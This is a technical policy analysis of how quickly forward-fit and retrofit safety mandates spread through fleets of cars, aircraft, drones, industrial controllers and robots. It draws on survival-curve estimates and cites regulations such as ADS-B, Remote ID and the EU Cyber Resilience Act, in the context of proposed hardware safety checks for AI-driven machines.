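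The institute estimates future sales and, instead of using a Weibull curve, removes vehicles at the rate at which past vehicles of each age disappeared, assuming that this rate will keep slowing a little. It then fits a statistical curve to the share of vehicles with the feature. That curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, and the institute warns that nobody knows how the last 5 percent will behave, because no feature has yet reached every vehicle. Collectors may keep some cars indefinitely. The counts also leave out vehicles more than 40 model years old. Under a Weibull curve with shape 2 and a 20-year mean, these make up only about 1 percent of the fleet, but leaving them out would greatly affect an estimate of when coverage reaches 99 percent.

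Earlier studies by the institute found that vehicles with ESC stay in the fleet longer than vehicles without it, which contradicts the formula's assumption that all units survive equally well. The Highway Loss Data Institute mentions this as a possible reason for slower turnover. This kind of slowdown does little harm to coverage because, in a fleet of constant size, the uncovered share depends only on how quickly owners scrap vehicles without ESC. If vehicles with ESC last longer, people buy fewer new ones, but they scrap the old ones without it as fast as before.

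### Rear cameras and automatic braking

The United States has required rear cameras on new vehicles under 10,000 pounds since May 1, 2018. In 2023, five years later, they were available on 66 percent of registered vehicles and installed on 57 percent. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is close, had no mandate in force that year. It was available on 36 percent of registered vehicles and installed on 28 percent.

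The gap between the share of vehicles available with a feature and the share that have it is largest while the feature is still a costly option. In 2023, adaptive cruise control with lane centering was available on 12 percent of vehicles, but only 5 percent had it. The institute calculates that counting every option as a sale would move the estimated date when half the fleet has a feature one to five years earlier. A regulator would similarly overestimate how quickly a hardware check spreads if it counted the models on sale with the check instead of the machines that contain it.

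The next table repeats the test for all three features. Each row starts the formula from the earlier count and assumes that vehicles last 20 years on average, sales stay constant and every new vehicle has the feature from then on.

| Feature and starting count | Target | Formula, shape 3 | Formula, shape 2 | Institute's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC available, 47% in 2014 | Share in 2023 | 82% | 77% | 80% (counted) |
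| ESC available, 47% in 2014 | Year of 95% | 2030 | 2035 | 2034 (forecast) |
| Rear cameras equipped, 57% in 2023 | Share in 2028 | 76% | 73% | 76% (forecast) |
| Rear cameras equipped, 57% in 2023 | Year of 95% | 2037 | 2042 | 2040 (forecast) |
| AEB equipped, 28% in 2023 | Share in 2028 | 51% | 49% | 51% (forecast) |
| AEB equipped, 28% in 2023 | Year of 95% | 2043 | 2049 | 2045 (forecast) |

Every figure from the institute matches one of the two shapes or lies between them, but only the 80 percent is a count. The others are forecasts, so the agreement is between two forecasting methods, which could both be wrong in the same way if owners change how long they keep their cars.

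The institute updated its forecasts in May 2025. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, reports that the updated forecasts are for 78 percent of registered vehicles to have rear cameras in 2029 and 55 percent to have front AEB. Applied to the 2023 counts, the formula gives 76 to 80 percent for cameras and 53 to 56 percent for AEB.

### What a mandate would have gained

In 2015 the institute also estimated how much a mandate would speed the spread of front crash prevention, a group of systems that warn the driver of a collision ahead or brake automatically. These systems were available on 5 percent of registered vehicles in 2014. Without a mandate, the institute expected availability to reach 95 percent in 2045. If the government had required the systems on all 2016 models, availability would have reached that level in 2039, six years earlier.

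The gap between the mandate and 95 percent coverage would thus have been 23 years. With a 20-year mean life and the institute's assumed sales growth of 2 percent, the formula gives 24 years under shape 3 and 28 under shape 2. Counting vehicles that already had the feature would reduce either figure by about a year. Shape 3 therefore matches the institute's result, while shape 2 gives a date about four years later.

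The six-year gain from a federal rule looks small because it is measured against a future in which manufacturers were already adding the feature to meet demand from customers and insurers. If turnover takes 23 years, reaching 95 percent in 2045 without a mandate is like having every new vehicle carry the feature from about 2022.

In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their new light vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024) names General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia as the five that passed the 95 percent mark during that production year. By 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) expected 95 percent of registered vehicles to have front crash prevention by 2044, close to the date it had forecast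 in 2015 for the technology's availability.

So the six years measure how much sooner a mandate would have spread the technology than voluntary fitting, and they are a poor guide to the effect of mandating a check that buyers do not want. Drivers will pay for a car that avoids crashes, but a laboratory gains much less from a synthesizer that refuses some of its orders. If nobody would fit such a check voluntarily, a mandate would produce nearly all of the coverage rather than just speed it up.

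### The 2029 braking standard

In 2024, US regulators finalised a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's guide *Advanced driver assistance*. The system must work in daylight and in the dark, and must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 miles per hour and for a pedestrian at up to 45. Mondaq's *NHTSA Year in Review* gives the start date as September 1, 2029, so manufacturers still have almost three years, and the government could still change the rule before it takes effect.

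By September 2029, almost every new car will have some form of AEB, but many existing systems were not built to the standard that takes effect then. In 2023, 28 percent of registered vehicles had some form of front AEB, and only 21 percent had AEB that detects pedestrians. If no vehicle sold before September 2029 met the full standard, the formula would put 50 percent coverage at about 2040 and 95 percent between 2055 and 2061. Some manufacturers will comply early, so the real dates should be sooner. Even if 95 percent of vehicles have AEB in 2045, many of them could fail the 2029 tests.

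Fitting safety equipment voluntarily before a mandate helps less when the final rule requires more than the early versions can do. The same would happen if makers of drones or synthesizers first sold machines with a simple check and a regulator later required a stronger one that needs new components. The earlier machines would count towards coverage only if the definition of coverage accepted the simple check.

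The 10,000-pound limit exempts heavier vehicles, even new ones. ESC had a similar gap. From model years 2013 to 2016, the only new vehicles in the institute's data without standard ESC were very large pickup trucks above that weight. All model lines had standard ESC by 2017.

Heavy freight trucks need their own survival curve because the European lifetimes cover only passenger cars and the 20-year American figure covers only cars and light trucks. Haulage companies use their trucks much more heavily than most families use a car, and some owners rebuild an old truck instead of replacing it, so applying the 20-year figure to heavy trucks would be a guess.

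### Electric cars in the European Union

Electric motors, like mandated safety hardware, spread through the fleet as new cars replace old ones. Möring-Martínez, Senzeybek and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of fleet turnover on electric vehicle uptake in Europe*, combined a forecast of new car sales with survival curves for the 27 EU countries and Norway. They assumed that every new car would be zero-emission from 2035.

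If cars keep leaving the fleet as they did in 2021, battery-electric cars would make up 36 percent of the stock in 2035, 57 percent in 2040 and 85 percent in 2050. The 2050 fleet would contain 249 million electric cars and about 44 million others, 15 years after the last sale of a new petrol or diesel car. The coverage formula produces the same rise from 36 to 85 percent in 15 years if the mean life is 19 years under shape 2 or 24 years under shape 3. Held and colleagues found an average of 21.8 years, which falls within that range.

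Möring-Martínez and colleagues also shortened and lengthened the 2021 lifespans by 20 percent. With shorter lifespans, which bring turnover to about its 2008 level, the electric share in 2050 rises to 92 percent. It falls to 78 percent with longer lifespans, which represent cars continuing to last longer. They used the 20 percent adjustment because measured lifespan curves for 2008 exist for only nine of the countries. For those nine, the electric share in 2050 is 98 percent with the 2008 curves and 90 percent with the 2021 curves.

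The mean vehicle lifespan in the nine countries rose from 15 years in 2008 to 18.9 in 2021. In the wider group, it rose in 24 of 31 countries between 2016 and 2021. Germany's went from 14.8 to 15.7 years and Italy's from 19.6 to 21.6, but Finland's fell from 24.9 to 21.7. A forecast that applies today's survival curve to a rule lasting 30 years should therefore include a version with longer lifespans.

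Differences between countries' survival curves have a much larger effect than the trend. With each country's sales unchanged, electric cars would make up 89 percent of the combined stock in 2040 if every country had Luxembourg's survival curve, and 20 percent if every country had Bulgaria's. The effects of lifetimes and sales were compared only for Austria. Its electric share in 2040 ranged from 22 to 92 percent with other countries' survival curves, but only from 56 to 89 percent with other countries' electric sales.

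The Luxembourg case shows how sensitive the result is, but it could not happen across Europe. If all 28 countries got rid of their cars after eight years, they would need buyers elsewhere.

Trade also makes the eastern European forecasts uncertain. The model puts Poland's electric share at 24 percent in 2040, or 58 percent if Poland had Germany's survival curve. It multiplies each year's new sales in a country by that country's survival curve, even where imports push the curve above 100 percent. Imported cars are therefore assigned the electric share of the importing country's own new sales. But a 12-year-old car that Poland imports from Germany in 2040 would actually come from German sales in 2028, which have a much higher electric share in the model than Polish sales. Poland's electric share could therefore be higher than forecast, or lower if German sellers mostly export their petrol cars.

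Möring-Martínez and colleagues checked their model against the actual electric share of the stock from 2014 to 2023 and found a typical error of 0.11 percentage points for the whole region. This is a weak test, because electric cars made up only 2 percent of the stock in 2023 and nearly all were only a few years old. Almost any survival curve gives the right answer for cars that young. The check confirms the early part of the rollout, but the forecast for 2050 depends on how long owners keep the petrol cars they buy in the early 2030s.

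## Aircraft and drones

Commercial jets last longer than most cars, and their lifetimes are better documented. Data firms track each jet by its tail number from delivery to scrapping, so analysts know its age at retirement. They disagree about which average best describes how long jets last.

### How long airliners last

*Trends in Fleet and Aircraft Retirement* (Jiang, 2015) gives Boeing's average retirement ages over the previous 15 years, excluding aircraft destroyed in accidents.

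| Type of jet | Passenger | Freighter |
|---|---|---|
| Single-aisle | 28 years | 38 years |
| Widebody (two aisles) | 25 years | 31 years |

Jiang, Magill and Murphy (2006), in *An Analysis of Airplane Retirements*, had already found the same retirement ages for passenger jets, with little difference between regions. They also found that since 2000 owners had retired only 1.6 percent of single-aisle jets and 1.9 percent of widebodies a year. Inverting those rates gives lifetimes of 62 and 53 years, about twice the actual retirement ages.

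The gap comes mostly from fleet growth. Boeing counted 4,000 single-aisle passenger jets in 1984 and 13,500 in 2014, an increase of about 4 percent a year. If every jet in a fleet growing that fast lasted exactly 31 years, 1.6 percent of the fleet would retire each year.

Airliner lifetimes also cluster more tightly than car lifetimes seem to. *Lifetime emissions from aircraft under a net-zero carbon budget* (Kumar and Rutherford, 2024) bases its forecasts on survival curves that fall steeply after about 20 years. Jiang and colleagues found that each aircraft model seems to have a threshold age after which owners retire it much faster. A Weibull shape parameter of 3 therefore suits airliners better than 2.

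### A second life carrying freight

Airlines can sell retired passenger jets for conversion to freighters. Workers remove the seats, cut a large cargo door into the side and strengthen the floor. By 2015, the average age at conversion for the older Boeing 737-300 and 737-400 had risen to 23. A jet converted at that age and scrapped at 38 carries freight for 15 years.

Freight companies can keep such old jets because they fly them less each year. Jiang and colleagues found that retired single-aisle freighters were older than retired passenger jets but had flown almost the same total hours.

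In-service cargo aircraft averaged 25 years old and passenger aircraft 13, according to *The older cargo fleet hampers emissions reductions* (2024) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The most common age band was 30 to 35 years for cargo aircraft and 5 to 10 for passenger aircraft. Converted jets made up 34 percent of the cargo fleet and as much as 66 percent in some age bands. In December 2025, IATA gave a much lower cargo average of 19.6 years, so the two counts probably cover different sets of aircraft.

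Conversions will continue to supply most additional freighters. Boeing's *Commercial Market Outlook 2026-2045* (2026) forecasts 2,930 freighter deliveries over 20 years, about two thirds of them conversions. CAPA's *Airbus* (2026) reports a similar Airbus forecast of 2,670 additions, including 1,700 conversions.

A forward-fit rule can miss converted jets, which are new to the cargo fleet but may be older than the rule. A passenger jet delivered a year before the mandate date could start carrying freight more than 20 years later, still without the required check. Countries that import used cars have the same problem. A regulator could avoid this for cargo jets by requiring the check at conversion, when workers already have much of the aircraft apart.

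### The dispute over shorter lives

In 2012 the aviation industry argued about whether jets had begun to retire younger. Aviation Week (2012) reported that average retirement ages had stayed between 28 and 30 years from 1997 to 2008, then dropped to 26.5 in 2009 and 24.8 in the first half of 2012. It cited high oil prices, new age limits on imported aircraft in several countries, and lenders who no longer wanted to finance old jets. Aviation Week's later article *Aircraft Retirement Rates Trend Even Younger In 2012* put the 2012 average at 23.2, the lowest in more than two decades.

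Investors commonly spread the cost of a jet over 25 years, so it mattered to them whether aircraft lives were shortening. Avolon (2012), an aircraft leasing company, defended the 25-year period and put the average retirement age since the 1950s at close to 26. Boeing also denied that lives were shortening. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, since a jet that lasts longer is worth more to its buyer.

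Much of the disagreement came from the choice of measure. AIN's *Lessor Dampens Speculation over Airliner Economic Lives* (2012) reports that owners had retired 130 aircraft of the Airbus A320 family, at an average age of 18.3 years. The average is low because it covers only early retirements. The retired aircraft were no more than 3 percent of the family, and none could have reached 28 because airlines received the first A320s in 1988.

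In its own study, Boeing also calculated survival curves, which avoid this error, for more than 31,000 Western-built jets, going back to the Comet in 1952. According to Jetrader's *Defining Airplane Economic Life* (2013), Jiang, who led the work, began by asking colleagues what an aircraft's "economic life" meant, and each gave a different answer.

An example from an appraisers' handbook shows how far the measures can differ. Owners scrap five of six identical aircraft at ages 20, 22, 24, 26 and 35, and the sixth is still flying at 36.

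- The five retired aircraft have an average age of 25.4 years.
- Half of the group has gone by age 24.
- The mean life of all six is at least 27.2 years, and it rises for as long as the last one flies.

The coverage formula needs the mean life of all six.

Boeing tracked the average age at retirement and the age by which half of a cohort had been retired. It judged both stable over 15 years, though it acknowledged that the average had dipped recently. Jetrader attributes the dip to the recession, a weak cargo market and the dismantling of some young jets for parts. Large groups of jets were also reaching retirement together because airlines had bought them together. Boeing's charts exclude jets with 90 seats or fewer, while many of the retirements Aviation Week counted were of small regional jets.

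Later evidence favours Avolon and Boeing. Aviation News Online's *Avolon publishes white paper on aircraft retirement and storage trends* (2015) reports a stable average retirement age of about 25 years, with more than half of fleets still in service beyond that age. By 2025 retirements were close to record lows, but this was partly due to a shortage of new aircraft, so it doesn't show that the earlier worries about fuel costs were baseless.

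Costs can change how long airlines keep a jet. De Jong (2022), in *Emission Pricing and Capital Replacement*, studied the European Union's charge for carbon emissions on flights within Europe, which began in 2012. Using North American fleets for comparison, he estimated that the charge led European airlines to retire their short-haul aircraft 2.8 years earlier. They kept long-haul aircraft, which were effectively exempt, about two years longer. His explanation is that airlines with limited budgets paid for early replacements by postponing others. A safety mandate that made only some types of aircraft costly to keep could likewise lead airlines to keep other types longer.

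### What the factories can deliver

Airlines can't replace old jets faster than manufacturers build new ones. In June 2026 IATA reported a record mean fleet age of 15.2 years and more than 18,000 aircraft on order. Six months earlier the backlog had been just over 17,000, equal to nearly 12 years of production and almost 60 percent of the active fleet, compared with the usual 30 to 40 percent. IATA did not expect supply to match demand again before 2031 to 2034.

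IATA's *The global commercial aircraft fleet* (2025) estimates that the shortage prevented about 2,400 retirements between 2019 and 2025, assuming airlines would otherwise have kept retiring aircraft at the average rate of 2010 to 2018. The shortage is about 5,300 aircraft when measured against the earlier trend in deliveries. Boeing's estimate, which the journalist Dan Catchpole reported in July 2026, is close to 2,000.

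The backlog also makes it especially important whether a rule covers aircraft that airlines have already ordered. If a mandate applied to every aircraft delivered after a certain date, coverage would start to rise at once. If it exempted those orders, manufacturers could spend up to 12 years delivering jets without the check.

Certification adds delay. IATA says approval of a new aircraft type, which used to take one to two years, now takes four or five. A device that could block a pilot's or autopilot's command would probably need lengthy testing of its own.

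### Coverage dates for airliners

The table applies the growth-adjusted coverage formula to the world's airliners, using a shape parameter of 3. The 3 percent growth rate is Boeing's forecast for the next 20 years.

| Assumptions | Years to 50% coverage | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life 26 years, 3% yearly growth | 10 | 29 |
| Mean life 28 years, 3% yearly growth | 11 | 31 |
| Mean life 26 years, constant fleet | 13 | 33 |
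| Mean life 28 years, constant fleet | 14 | 36 |

Under the first row's assumptions, a rule that took effect in January 2027 would cover half the fleet in 2037 and 95 percent in 2056.

Delivery and fleet forecasts support the first of those dates. IATA expects about 2,100 deliveries a year for the next five years, or 21,000 in a decade if that rate held. Oliver Wyman's *Global Fleet And MRO Market Forecast 2026-2036* (2026) forecasts a fleet of about 41,000 in 2036, so those deliveries would make up roughly half of it.

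The manufacturers' forecasts agree fairly well with the formula over 20 years. Boeing expects 43,625 deliveries by 2045, or 87 percent of the 50,095 jets it expects in the fleet that year. With a mean life of 26 years and 3 percent growth, the formula gives 86 percent. Coverage would be lower, at 81 percent, because some of the new jets would already have retired.

Airbus' *GSF 2025* (2025) forecasts that 5,800 of the 24,730 aircraft in service in 2024 will still be flying in 2044. These and its forecast of 43,420 deliveries add up to the whole 2044 fleet, which assumes that no new jet retires before then. If some do, more old aircraft would have to stay in service to reach the same fleet size, so 5,800 is probably too low.

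Boeing's *Commercial Market Outlook 2026* (Hulst, 2026) forecasts that new-generation jets, the more fuel-efficient models that airlines now buy, will grow from 32 percent of the fleet in 2025 to 75 percent in 2035 and 92 percent in 2045. Starting from the same 32 percent, the formula gives 71 percent for 2035 and 92 percent for 2045. The forecasts come from companies that sell aircraft, and they would be too optimistic if the shortage lasted longer than expected.

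### Light aircraft and the position-broadcasting rule

Small private aircraft are far older than airliners. The US Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013 put the average age of the country's small aeroplanes at 40 years.

The earlier method for cars assumes steady sales, so the mean life it gives for light aircraft, more than 60 years (40 divided by 0.64), is unreliable. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. The average age is high partly because owners look after old aircraft and partly because so few are new.

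So few new aircraft enter the fleet that a forward-fit rule would take generations to cover all of it. Aviation regulators therefore often add a date by which owners must retrofit older aircraft. They also do this because air traffic controllers can't safely rely on a new system to keep aircraft apart if it shows only some of the aircraft in an area.

Retrofit deadlines are also easier to enforce for aircraft than for most other equipment. Every aircraft has a registration number, an inspector normally examines it each year, and a qualified mechanic must approve changes. Cockpit electronics are fairly easy to replace, but changing the engines of older jets is much harder and has been rare. De Jong cites an estimate that all such engine changes in aviation's history saved only 0.1 percent of emissions.

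The US rule on ADS-B Out is an example of a retrofit deadline. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position to controllers and nearby aircraft about once a second. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the rule in May 2010 and required the equipment from January 1, 2020, which gave owners more than nine and a half years to prepare.

The simplest units for a light aircraft eventually cost around $2,000 before installation, and many owners paid several times that. The FAA offered some owners a $500 rebate. Airliners cost far more to equip.

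Owners could keep unequipped aircraft after the deadline, but the equipment is compulsory around busy airports and in most airspace above 10,000 feet. Gliders, balloons and aircraft designed without an engine-driven electrical system have some exemptions. Airlines whose satellite receivers weren't accurate enough could get an exemption until the end of 2024.

By the deadline, nearly all US airliners and roughly half of the light aircraft in use had the equipment. Equipping only new aircraft would have achieved much less. Manufacturers worldwide delivered a little over 10,000 piston-engined aeroplanes in the 2010s, and American owners had about 140,000 in use. Even if all the new aeroplanes had been equipped and sold to American owners, only about 7 percent of that fleet would have had the equipment.

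For airliners, the formula gives 37 percent coverage after nine and a half years in a constant fleet and 47 percent in one growing 3 percent a year. The US figure would probably have been closer to 37 percent, because the US fleet is mature and grows slowly. In either case, retrofits accounted for most of the coverage.

In June 2026 IATA asked regulators for realistic deadlines on new aircraft equipment, and named ADS-B among the requirements that concerned it. It wants deadlines to allow for certification, equipment supply and installation capacity.

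ADS-B Out is easier to add to an old aircraft than the devices that some AI safety researchers propose for blocking unsafe commands, because it only transmits information. A blocking device has to sit between the controls and the parts they move, so fitting one would mean changing the aircraft's most safety-critical systems.

### Drones and Remote ID

Consumer drones have much shorter lives than crewed aircraft. They crash often, their batteries wear out, and new models soon make them look dated. But reliable measurements of their lifespans are scarce. The US register can't be used to build a survival curve, because a recreational pilot can use one registration number for several drones and nobody has to report throwing a drone away.

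A mean drone life of three to five years is a plausible guess. With a Weibull shape parameter of 2, a forward-fit rule would then reach 50 percent coverage in 1.6 to 2.7 years and 95 percent in 4.7 to 7.8 years. If a drone's chance of going out of use each year did not depend on its age, 95 percent coverage would take 9 to 15 years.

These figures describe drones in use, but a drone left in a cupboard may need only a new battery to fly again. Large agricultural and military drones cost much more than consumer models and may last much longer.

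In the US, the FAA's Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, applies to old drones as well as new ones. It requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Manufacturers had to build this into new drones from September 2022. Pilots had to comply a year later, but the FAA held off enforcement until March 2024, partly because add-on modules for older drones were hard to find.

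Owners of older drones can attach one of these modules, which typically cost less than $300, but must then keep the drone in sight. They can also fly without Remote ID inside areas the FAA has approved for the purpose. Recreational drones weighing 250 grams or less are exempt.

In the 18 months between the manufacturers' deadline and the start of enforcement, forward-fit alone would have covered about 47 percent of drones with a three-year mean life, or 29 percent with a five-year mean life. Some older drones needed no module because they already had suitable radios. DJI, the largest manufacturer, added Remote ID to several such models, including the Air 2S, through a software update. Few if any drones contain an unused component that could check a safety proof, so a software update could not provide the check that Tegmark and Omohundro want before take-off.

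There seems to be no official count of how many drones comply with the Remote ID rule. A drone that breaks the rule sends no Remote ID signal, so counting signals can't show what share of drones don't comply. An inspector needs radar, cameras or another kind of radio receiver to find those drones.

Home-built drones are even harder to cover. The FAA exempts them from the manufacturing requirements, although their pilots must attach a module or stay inside an approved area. Hobbyists can buy the motors, frame and flight controller (the circuit board that sets the speed of each motor) separately and load free software onto the board. A mandate on finished drones would not cover these machines, no matter how long the regulator waited. The mandate would have to cover flight controllers, and even then people could build their own controllers from general-purpose chips.

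## Industrial controllers and robots

The evidence on how long the computers that run factory machines last is much weaker than the evidence for cars and airliners. Governments register every car and airliner, so researchers can count how many of each age are still in use, but factory owners generally don't have to register these computers.

### What a controller does and where a check could go

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine or one part of a plant. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. For a heated tank, it compares the temperature with the target and sets how far the steam valve opens. A distributed control system (DCS) runs a whole refinery or power station by dividing this work among many local controllers, which operators supervise from a control room. According to the US National Institute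 of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), PLCs can serve as the local controllers in a larger system or run a smaller process, such as car assembly, with little human involvement.

A cryptographic proof is easiest to check inside the controller, where the command is still digital. A separate device on the cable to the valve would avoid modifying the controller, but many valves are controlled by a plain electric current of 4 to 20 milliamps, which can't carry a signature or a proof. The device could enforce a fixed limit, such as never opening the valve more than 60 percent, but it would need its own data connection to check anything more complicated. Electronics built into the valve or motor drive would have the same problem wherever the plant uses analogue wiring.

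Many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites already have a related device, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. If the pressure in a tank rises too high, it can close the feed valve whatever command the controller has sent. But it responds to the state of the process, not to the command itself, so it would not stop a command that spoiled a batch of medicine while keeping every pressure and temperature within limits.

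Engineers traditionally kept these safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controllers, but NIST notes that some newer designs exchange data with those controllers. This connection can give an attacker a way in. In 2017, attackers planted malware in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

Refusing a command can also be more dangerous in a plant than in a laboratory. A DNA synthesizer that refuses an order makes nothing, but a controller that refuses to open a cooling valve may cause an accident. Designers would have to work out which state is safe for each output and make the check fast enough not to delay the process. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

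### How long controllers last

NIST puts the lifetime of plant control technology at 10 to 15 years, "and sometimes longer", compared with three to five years for office computers. *The ICS device life cycle*, a textbook passage from Safari Books Online, gives 20 to 30 years or more for some industrial control equipment. Both figures are rules of thumb. Neither source cites a survey or makes clear whether its range is how long the average unit lasts, which the coverage formula uses, or how long engineers plan for it to last.

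Search engines such as Shodan scan the internet for connected devices, and many controllers return their model number and firmware version. These scans can prove that an old model is still in use, but they rarely show a unit's age, because makers sell some models for decades. They also miss every controller that the internet can't reach. The sample could be older than average, because plants that leave their controllers exposed may also neglect to replace them.

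Manufacturers publish the dates when they will stop selling a model and stop supplying parts for it. These dates reliably record what the manufacturer offers, and the end-of-sale date also gives a minimum age for units still in use. If a manufacturer stopped selling a model in 2017, any unit still running in 2026 is at least about nine years old. The dates don't show how many units customers have scrapped.

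The best evidence of controller lifetimes would come from plant maintenance records that show when each controller was installed and removed, and that include units still running. Even then, researchers would have to decide what counts as one controller. Many PLCs consist of modules on a rack, and a plant may replace the processor after 12 years but keep the input and output cards for 30. For a safety mandate, the relevant lifetime is that of the module that would contain the check.

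Without such records, 15 years is a reasonable low guess for the mean service life, and 25 years is a reasonable high guess. The evidence is too limited to choose between them.

### Why controllers outlive their support

Siemens launched its S7-300 controller in the mid-1990s and began phasing it out in October 2023. It planned to supply spare parts until 2033. Rockwell Automation, an American competitor, sold its PLC-5 from the mid-1980s until 2017.

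These dates allow a rough estimate of what share of S7-300s will outlast their parts supply. Suppose Siemens sold the same number every year from 1995 to 2023 and that lifetimes follow a Weibull curve with shape 2. About 40 percent of the units running in 2023 would still be running in 2033 if the mean life were 15 years, and two thirds if it were 25 years. Actual sales were surely less even, but in both cases a large share of owners would have to find parts elsewhere or replace a working controller.

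Replacing a controller is expensive mainly because the plant has to stop. Suppose a new controller costs $5,000 and the plant loses $20,000 for every hour it is idle. A two-day changeover then costs almost $1 million, nearly all of it from lost production. Owners therefore wait for planned overhauls to replace controllers, and a controller not replaced in one overhaul may stay until the next. NIST reports that plants have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test new components exhaustively before using them.

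The new controller may also need a new program. Engineers often wrote the old one for that particular hardware with the maker's own tools, and some of those engineers will have retired. The plant's operator may have to translate the program, test it against the real process and, in industries such as pharmaceuticals, show again that the plant meets regulatory standards. The old programming software may run only on an operating system that no longer gets updates.

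Keeping an old controller can be fairly cheap compared with replacing it. Dealers buy used modules from plants that close or modernise and resell them to plants that still use the old equipment. Each plant that upgrades adds to the supply of spares, which helps keep the last units of a discontinued model in use.

Some of the same obstacles hinder retrofits. NIST warns that old controllers may lack the computing power for modern security functions such as encryption, and that adding it may be impossible. Sometimes only the original vendor can service a system, and the owner can lose that service by installing another company's product without the vendor's approval.

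### The 12-year rule for robots

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, paints or moves parts under the command of its own controller. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, publishes the standard worldwide count. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports 5 million robots in use in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and more than 600,000 new installations.

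The 5 million figure is an estimate that depends on an assumed lifetime. The IFR assumes that every robot stays in service for exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). It therefore calculates the stock as the sum of the last 12 years' installations, except in Japan, where the national robot association reports its own figure.

The stock of robots grew by 9 percent to 5 million, a gain of about 410,000. Factories installed 600,000 robots, which implies that about 190,000 left the stock. That is approximately the number installed in 2013, which the method removes on schedule, although nobody observed those robots being scrapped.

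The IFR's model assumes that every robot lasts exactly 12 years, so these figures can't provide an independent estimate of robot lifetimes. Simple calculations don't recover even that assumption, since dividing the stock by yearly installations gives about 8 years and inverting the retirement rate gives about 24. The same distortion appeared in the estimates for American cars, but it is much larger here because robot sales have grown faster.

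If robots lasted 15 years, the 2025 stock would also include those installed from 2011 to 2013, adding around half a million robots, or 10 percent. If annual sales were constant, the same change would add 25 percent. Rapid sales growth makes the published total less sensitive to the assumed lifetime, because factories bought far fewer robots in those earlier years.

The main test of the 12-year figure is a pilot study from 2000, in which the IFR and a United Nations agency asked major robot makers about it. The study suggested that the real average could be closer to 15 years. IFR's *WR Industrial Robots 2017 Chapter 1* (2017) and the 2025 edition both use the 12-year assumption and cite this study. Robot makers may not know when a customer's customer scrapped a robot.

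Müller also mentions evidence for shorter lives. German tax tables spread the cost of a robot over five or six years, and American tax law uses five. He considers these figures too low because owners can refurbish robots, but he expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years. If one new robot in five lasted 4 years and the rest lasted 15, the mean would be 12.8 years, close to the IFR's figure, but most robots would last longer than that.

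Japanese data provide only a weak check. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) gives a Japanese stock of 450,500 robots and 44,500 installations for 2024, a ratio of about 10 years. Installations fell to 36,219 the following year, which would raise the ratio to more than 12 years for the same stock. The Japanese association also calculates its stock, so even a steadier ratio would not show how long robots last in practice.

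### Growth without retirement

Robot sales are growing fast enough to considerably raise the share of robots with a mandated safety check, even if no old robots are scrapped. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year. If every new robot had to carry the check from January 2027, sales kept growing at that rate, and no robots were retired, half of all robots would have the check in less than seven years. The other half would be the 5.7 million robots installed before the mandate.

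With a mean life of 15 years, a Weibull shape of 2 and the same growth, half the stock would have the check after 5.3 years and 95 percent after 18. About a million of the original robots would still be in use at 18 years. Without growth, reaching 50 and 95 percent would take 8.1 and 23.5 years.

The IFR's method would omit those robots, because its estimate of the stock at the end of 2038 would count only robots installed from 2027 onwards. A regulator who relied on it would report 100 percent coverage. Under the 15-year assumptions, about 16 percent of the robots in use, or around 2 million, would still lack the check.

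Countries also differ widely from the worldwide average. Factories in China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. If China did not adopt the mandate, most new robots could lack the check, and growth would increase the number of unprotected machines. In Japan, the robots installed in 2025 equalled only 8 percent of the previous year's stock, compared with 13 percent worldwide, so a Japanese mandate would depend more on old robots wearing out.

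Refurbishment could slow or speed the rollout of a mandate. It keeps old robot arms in use, but a refurbisher often has the chance to fit a new controller. A mandate that covered replacement controllers would reach some old robots years before their owners scrapped them.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats old equipment

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network, including most modern controllers. It does not require hardware that blocks unsafe commands, but a hardware safety mandate could copy its approach to equipment already in use.

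The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design products to meet the Act's security requirements, assess whether they do, and fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period. That period must normally be at least five years, which is much shorter than the life of most plant equipment, but manufacturers must set a longer one for products they expect customers to use for longer.

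The European Commission confirmed the December 2027 date in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance changed no dates or duties, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission repeated the date in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

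The Act's transitional clause, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 69 Transitional provisions*, exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 from the Act's requirements unless someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. EU product law applies this test to each unit, not to the model as a whole, so new units that a manufacturer supplies after the deadline must comply even if it launched the design earlier. Distributors can still sell units that the manufacturer supplied before the deadline, which gives buyers and dealers a reason to stock up.

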